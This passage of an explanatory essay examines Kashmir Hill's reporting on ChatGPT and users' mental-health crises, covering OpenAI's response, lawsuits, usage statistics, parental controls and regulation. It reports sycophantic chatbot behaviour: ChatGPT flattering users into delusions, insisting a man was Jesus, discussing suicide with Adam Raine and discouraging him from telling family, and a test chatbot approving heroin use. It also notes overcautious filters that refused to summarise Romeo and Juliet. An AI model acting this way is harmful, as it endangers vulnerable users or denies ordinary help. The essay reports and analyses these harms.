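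Krueger's account is more damaging to OpenAI than the psychiatric paper, because a company can plausibly miss a journal article but not a dispute among its own staff. It also makes Hill's charge more precise by showing that people at OpenAI had recognised that vulnerable users could come to depend on a chatbot and get dangerous answers from it. However, the investigation does not show that anyone there predicted three-week delusions in people with no psychiatric history.

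### OpenAI's answer and the lawsuits

OpenAI describes the same months as a period in which it found a rare problem and fixed it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the Times that the emails Altman received in March put a new kind of behaviour "on our radar". Altman concluded publicly that a very small percentage of users in "mentally fragile states" could have serious problems. In June the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff how his team was making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable people, and employees afterwards told him stories about their own relatives and friends. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

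Many customers did not want the safer model, GPT-5. They complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI made GPT-4o available again. Hill said one person she spoke to compared this to making cars without seatbelts after learning that seatbelts save lives. But she also saw the company's difficulty, because she had preferred ChatGPT to its duller rivals and thinks a livelier chatbot may be less safe. Therapists told her that some people benefit from talking to a chatbot, much as they would from keeping a journal, and that people will tell it things they would hide from a human for fear of being judged. OpenAI's safer model therefore lacked something that many users valued, though this does not answer the complaint about GG, since a chatbot can be warm without giving false praise.

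OpenAI denies the Raine family's accusations. In another case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Hill's reporting bears mostly on whether a company can know that its product is likely to harm some of its users, rather than whether it can know what one user will do.

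At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate a group of California lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. The judge paused them until a trial judge was assigned. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, the cases arise from GPT-4o and raise common questions of law and fact. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) also lists a suit by Brooks, so he now has a financial interest in how people understand his story, although the transcript that Hill and Freedman relied on predates his suit.

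Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) explains that the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and mimicry of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Bernard and Hendrix note that this closely resembles the states' earlier case against Meta, which was settled in August. The states' lawyers thus take up Hill's comparison with social media, but they go further than she does, because she never said that OpenAI set out to make people dependent.

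These are allegations, and coordinating the cases determines only how the California courts will handle them. As of mid-October, the Raines had no known trial date, and no court was known to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused their son's death.

### "Edge cases"

Hill told The Verge that companies tend to call delusions and breakdowns "edge cases," an engineering term for rare situations at the limits of what a product was built to handle. She questioned whether the term was accurate and said the companies' own data probably held part of the answer.

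OpenAI published some of that data a month later. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages come to these numbers of people:

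| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so their numbers shouldn't be added together. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially and that its system flags some people who are well. The user base is so large that wrongly flagging one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 false alarms for psychosis or mania. The system also misses some people, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

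Even a perfect count would not show how many people ChatGPT had harmed. OpenAI points out that mental distress exists in every society, so a product with so many users will have distressed people among them. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If ChatGPT's users resembled the general population, more than two million of them would have the condition even if they had never used the app. The 560,000 include people who were already ill, people who became ill for other reasons, and possibly people whom ChatGPT made ill.

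OpenAI's figures don't show how common these crises were in the spring of 2025, because it took its sample after releasing GPT-5, which was safer than the product Brooks and Raine used. Hill wondered on Galaxy Brain how much higher the numbers had been earlier. Each percentage also covers a single week, and different people have crises in different weeks, so the total over a year would be larger. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that between 5% and 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. These crises affect a small share of users, but far too many people for OpenAI to treat its replies to them as a minor detail.

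Hill's evidence has the opposite weakness, because it consists of detailed cases with no reliable total. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These figures are minimums, since Hill could count only people who wrote to her or whom she and her colleagues found. She admits that her inbox leaves out people ChatGPT has helped, so it can't be used to weigh harm against benefit. But the emails Altman received in March are a useful check on her inbox, because they went to a different person and OpenAI itself considered the behaviour new.

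In January 2026 Hill and Valentino-DeVries turned to clinicians. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists told the Times about patients who used chatbots, and most of what they described was negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). Some said they were treating patients as they would treat people with an addiction. Clinicians are a better source than an inbox in one respect, because they are trained to tell a breakdown from an odd conversation, and many know what a patient was like before. But they mostly see people who are already unwell, and those who agree to talk to a newspaper about chatbots are unlikely to be typical of their profession.

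Even many such reports would not settle whether chatbots cause breakdowns. In a larger American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, as many as 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. When use is that common, many people who have a breakdown will have been talking to a chatbot beforehand by coincidence.

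Hill suggested to The Verge that companies could look for people who used a chatbot eight hours a day for three weeks and then disappeared. That search would find some cases like Brooks's, but also people who had finished a big project or moved to a rival product. OpenAI's A/B tests, in which some users got HH and others got a different version, might give better evidence. If the company assigned users at random, as is usual, it could estimate the effect of the more flattering version by comparing how many people in each group later showed signs of mania or delusion. However, the tests may have been too short, and crises too rare, for a difference to show up.

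## What companies, users and regulators should do

Hill told The Verge that if someone talks to ChatGPT for six, seven or eight hours a day for weeks, OpenAI should perhaps check in on that person, or at least make sure the conversation hasn't gone wrong. She also thinks the company should step in when a user asks "am I crazy?", as Brooks did repeatedly. She wants chatbots to be safe for adults as well as children, because she has interviewed people of all ages who had breakdowns.

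OpenAI can already measure how long someone has been chatting without reading the messages, and existing software can easily detect when users ask about their own sanity. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety lead who analysed the Brooks transcript, says in the Financial Times' *Artificial intimacy* (2026) that tools for spotting excessive validation exist but seem to go unused.

Both checks would flag many people who are well. A programmer may have ChatGPT open all day, and "am I crazy?" is often a figure of speech. These mistakes would be a serious problem if OpenAI locked the account, but they matter little if the chatbot just asks how the user is doing, or if a more careful system then reviews the conversation.

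A lawsuit filed in July 2026 suggests what can happen when nobody acts on a warning sign. Michael Lines alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT convinced him that he was Jesus and later led him to attempt suicide. His logs show that ChatGPT persisted even after he said he was worried he was delusional, according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026).

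### When a user is suicidal

Hill told The Jordan Harbinger Show that she had asked OpenAI why ChatGPT doesn't end a conversation when someone keeps talking about suicide. The company replied that mental health experts had advised against doing so, because ChatGPT should not abandon a person in crisis who has turned to it. When Hill repeated this to Adam Raine's parents, they said they would rather it had abandoned him than kept talking to him about how to die.

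The experts Hill consulted all said that someone with thoughts of self-harm should not be talking to a chatbot. They recommended a *warm handoff*, which means moving the person from the chatbot to a human who can help, and making that step as easy as possible. Hill noticed that ChatGPT never asked Raine afterwards whether he had called the crisis line. It also has no way to send anyone to check on a user.

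A warm handoff addresses both OpenAI's worry and the Raines', because the chatbot can refuse to discuss methods and still keep talking with the person until somebody else takes over. But it would have to keep asking and encourage the person to tell family or friends, which ChatGPT sometimes discouraged Raine from doing. Hill has not said whether she thinks a chatbot should ever discuss suicidal thoughts, and there is little evidence on whether people do better when it keeps talking or when it stops.

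After Hill's article about Raine, OpenAI tightened its filters so much that for a while ChatGPT would not summarise *Romeo and Juliet* and referred people who asked to a suicide hotline. More seriously, the change upset some users who wanted to talk about what they were going through. A few days after Hill recorded her interview with The Verge, Sam Altman wrote that ChatGPT would eventually identify users' ages and stop discussing suicide with teenagers. That does not settle the harder question of how it should respond to adults who bring up suicide.

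### Reminders and labels

Some experts told Hill that companies should stop making chatbots that say "I" and pretend to have tastes, and that chatbots should often remind users they are talking to a machine. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who often appears with her, said at a Seattle event in April 2026 that a chatbot should say no when someone asks whether it is real, and should not initiate a personal relationship (Tech Policy Lab, *TPL joins UW partners in hosting journalists to discuss risks, realities*, 2026).

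This advice to remind users that they are talking to a machine fits Horwitz's case of the man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot. It would have helped less in Hill's best-known cases. Ayrin knew all along that Leo was software and loved him anyway. Brooks's friends believed his theory because they thought an extremely intelligent machine had checked it, so a reminder that ChatGPT was a machine might have strengthened their belief. It would be more useful to remind people that the chatbot can't verify a discovery and tends to agree with the user.

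Hill doesn't think the line at the bottom of the ChatGPT screen, which tells users that it can make mistakes, covers all the ways a conversation can go wrong. She has heard people compare chatbots to cigarettes, which harm some smokers far more than others but carry a warning for everyone. She asks whether chatbots need stronger labels but leaves the question open. A label is easy to add, but someone who has been told for three weeks that he is a genius will probably have stopped noticing it. Other experts suggested using the product itself to teach people how chatbots work, which could at least happen during the conversation.

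### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first visible change was a reminder to take a break. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The post also shows the new message, which asks whether this is a good time for a break and offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

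Hill posted a picture of the message and criticised it. She told Galaxy Brain that the "Keep chatting" button stood out in black and that it wasn't clear what the other button did. The head of OpenAI's model behaviour team replied on X that this version had run for only three days after the launch. The company had replaced it with a message that just checks in and that users can close by clicking an "x".

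That answers her complaint about the button but not her larger doubt about whether such reminders work at all. She had read internal TikTok documents, released in a lawsuit over social media addiction, in which the company found that most people kept watching after being told to take a break. OpenAI is not known to have published results for its reminder.

The second change was to send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that OpenAI says is safer. Hill assumed that it gives more weight to its safeguards and less to the history of the conversation. She hoped this would help, but she did not know how OpenAI would identify the messages or whether the model would stay safe through an eight-hour conversation. A filter for distress could also easily miss messages from someone like Brooks, because much of what he wrote expressed excitement about mathematics.

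OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to recognise distress better. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave Hill an example. If a user said he loved talking to ChatGPT so much that he didn't need sleep, the old version might have congratulated him. The new one recognises a possible manic episode and tells him that sleep is important.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that, after it worked with more than 170 mental health experts, responses that fell short of its standards had dropped by 65% to 80%. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, from 77% to 91% for suicide and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. These are large improvements, though OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test. OpenAI also reported that the model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, but outside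 researchers who tested newer models in 2026 found more failures as conversations got longer.

In May 2026, OpenAI again addressed the weakness that experts had described to Hill, this time with what it calls safety summaries. These help ChatGPT take account of warning signs from earlier in a conversation or from previous ones. NeuronFeed reports that in long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases where the user might hurt someone else. Neither figure shows how often the model still fails. According to OpenAI, the summaries at first covered only these two dangers, so a user who slowly came to believe he had broken the internet's encryption may not have benefited.

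### Parental controls

The Raine case led most directly to parental controls, which OpenAI launched on 29 September 2025. Adam's mother had asked how he could talk about suicide with ChatGPT for more than a month without it alerting anyone. Software now looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small trained team at OpenAI reviews what it finds. If the team sees signs of acute distress, it contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. OpenAI accepts that some alerts will be false alarms, according to HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025).

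Parents can also turn off memory for their child, but they can't read the child's conversations. OpenAI had promised the memory option earlier that month in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.

ChatGPT's parental controls depend on the family setting them up. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) explains that parents have to invite their child to link accounts. The teenager can undo the link at any time, although Thurrott reports that the parents are then told. Hill was cautious when she discussed the plans on The Verge before the launch. The experts she had asked were sceptical, and Character.AI, a company that makes role-playing chatbots, had already tried something similar. It introduced parental controls after a Florida teenager's death, but teenagers had to send the invitation to their parents. When Hill asked how many did, the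 company more or less admitted that it wasn't yet common.

Hill also relayed an objection from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media and technology for families. It argued that parental controls make parents responsible for protecting their children from a product that the company should have made safe. The Star reports that OpenAI developed its controls with Common Sense Media, which presumably thought them worth having, even if they were not enough.

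An alert to Adam Raine's parents in March might have saved him, since they had no idea he was suicidal. But they also didn't know how he was using ChatGPT, and parents in that position have little reason to link their accounts to their child's. Parental controls also do nothing for adults, who make up most of the people in Hill's stories about delusions.

### Privacy and dullness

Many of these remedies require the company to monitor its users more closely. Hill told Galaxy Brain that, as a privacy reporter, she is very concerned about how much people disclose to chatbots. But she also faults OpenAI for not having looked for signs of distress in those conversations, and she has not explained in detail how she would balance privacy with such monitoring. Stewart, Saubestre and Gardner (2026) argue in *How should we approach chatbots’ mental health and privacy concerns?* that any response to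 the mental health risks must also protect users' privacy.

Hill's own two proposals are among the less intrusive. Counting hours does not require reading the user's conversations, and if ChatGPT asks a user whether he is all right, nobody else has to find out. A review by OpenAI's staff is more intrusive, and an alert to a parent is more intrusive still. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and others may stop confiding in ChatGPT if they think it could report them. According to Claims Journal's account of the launch, OpenAI tries to limit the intrusion by giving parents enough information to start a conversation without showing them what the teenager wrote.

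Safety summaries raise the problem for adults too, because they are stored notes on some of a person's worst moments. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own evaluations, so some of the notes are probably wrong.

Hill also worries that making chatbots safer will make them duller. The complaints about GPT-5 gave her good reason to worry, but the conflict may be smaller than it looked in 2025. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without safety summaries. This makes sense, because a safeguard that acts only when someone is in danger doesn't affect other conversations. Reducing flattery is harder, since it changes how the chatbot talks to everyone, and many people like being flattered.

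### What chatbots are good for

Hill does not tell people to stop using chatbots. She finds ChatGPT useful for analysing data and even for health questions, though not serious ones. She often mentions a man who wanted to cut down on salt, started eating bromide on ChatGPT's advice and had a psychotic breakdown.

She also grants that chatbots can help people emotionally, as a kind of interactive journal, although she prefers a paper one. One therapist told her that a chatbot is a "self-help bot", not therapy. People can keep discussing the same problem with a chatbot after their friends would have tired of hearing about it. In one study she cites, people rated ChatGPT's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis line workers. The ratings measure only how the replies read, and a crisis line worker can do more for a caller than write a sympathetic message.

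The best evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a chatbot built for treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested it with 210 adults. After four weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. But the researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, and nobody was doing that for Adam Raine. It is also easier for a treatment to outperform a waiting list than another treatment.

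Hill advises against using chatbots for crises and big decisions. She told The Verge about a study in which a fictional former heroin addict, invented by the researchers, asked a chatbot whether he could use a little heroin to help him at work. It said yes, if he thought he could handle it. Hill described this as a conversation with ChatGPT, but Jordan Harbinger, discussing what seems to be the same study, said the chatbots had been optimised for engagement. The example is therefore better evidence of what that kind of training can do than of how ChatGPT usually answers.

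### Advice to users

Hill's main advice is to start a search with a chatbot but not end it there. She gave this advice in several interviews in 2025 and again in Seattle in April 2026. The advice works well for questions that other sources can answer, such as what a medicine does. It is harder to follow when someone asks a chatbot about a marriage or a new theory of mathematics, and Hill told Harbinger that the spirals tend to start with these more personal or creative uses.

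Horwitz suggests asking ChatGPT the same question in different ways to see whether the answers agree. Brooks's experience with Gemini suggests also asking a different chatbot, or at least opening a chat with no record of the earlier conversation.

Hill advises users to consider turning memory off for the same reason. She said that when people do this and start a new chat, "the spirits are gone". The evidence for this advice is modest. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's review of the April 2025 update, which found that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse but found no evidence that it did so broadly. Turning memory off has little downside, but it doesn't help someone who stays in the same long chat.

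Hill admits she has no good answer for people worried about a friend or relative. Telling the friend or relative outright that ChatGPT is wrong tends to make them angry. One therapist told Hill he had freed a patient from a delusion by treating it as an addiction and looking for the problem that had driven the man to the chatbot. This is only one case, but his approach is a sensible place to begin. It also helps to know how people use chatbots before anything goes wrong. Hill asked Harbinger what he put into ChatGPT and how often he used it, and these are good questions to ask friends.

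Above all, Hill wants people to spend most of their time with other people. Some of those who have recovered agree. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes the Human Line, a support group of about 200 people that Brooks helped to found. James, a moderator, had spent $900 on a computer to rescue what he thought was a conscious being inside ChatGPT. A few paragraphs into the Times's article about Brooks, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. He values the group because its members, unlike ChatGPT, disagree with him and don't always reply at once. The group has not been tested as a treatment, and people it didn't help may have left.

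### Regulators

Hill is much less specific about the law. She told The Verge that companies need safety teams with real power, and that it is then up to regulators to make sure the products are safe. She pointed out to Harbinger that no federal authority reviews chatbots before their release or tests them for psychological harm, and that people have long asked for one. But she did not say what such an authority should test for, or whether it should be able to keep a product off the market. Her call for regulation is hard to judge without those details, though a reporter may have good reasons not to draft legislation.

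Hill was most interested in one question the Federal Trade Commission sent to chatbot companies in September 2025. The commission asked how they make money from engagement and how they measure the harm their products do. Hill wondered how thorough their testing was and doubted that they tested what happens when users wear down the safeguards. The inquiry was a study, which can lead to a report or later enforcement but does not itself impose rules. As of December 2026, the commission is not known to have published its findings.

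California moved faster. When Hill spoke to The Verge, a bill on companion chatbots by State Senator Steve Padilla was still before the legislature. It was meant to protect users from the addictive and isolating aspects of chatbots, according to KQED's *How to talk with your kids about AI companion bots*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law adopts two of the suggestions Hill had relayed, but the regular reminders are only for minors, so Brooks, an adult, would not have received them.

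Hill also mentioned that some states had banned the use of AI for therapy. Illinois and Nevada passed such laws in 2025. These laws mainly restrict what companies and therapists can offer as treatment, so they probably do little for someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

Lawmakers have since continued to focus on children. In KUOW's *Live*, Hill and Horwitz discussed a law Washington State passed in 2026 that limits the kinds of conversations chatbots can have with minors. JCOTS, a legislative commission on technology in Virginia, followed its earlier study of chatbots with *AI Chatbots* (2026), which is about companionship and minors.

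Rules for children are easier to pass, partly because a company can alert a parent or block a subject without seeming to insult the user. Adults can reasonably object to both measures, so protecting them depends more on how the chatbot behaves by default. In Seattle, Hill gave OpenAI some credit for this, saying it has large safety teams and publishes safety studies, which social media companies did not do. Horwitz was less hopeful because every company says it cares about responsible design, but the financial incentives all work against it.
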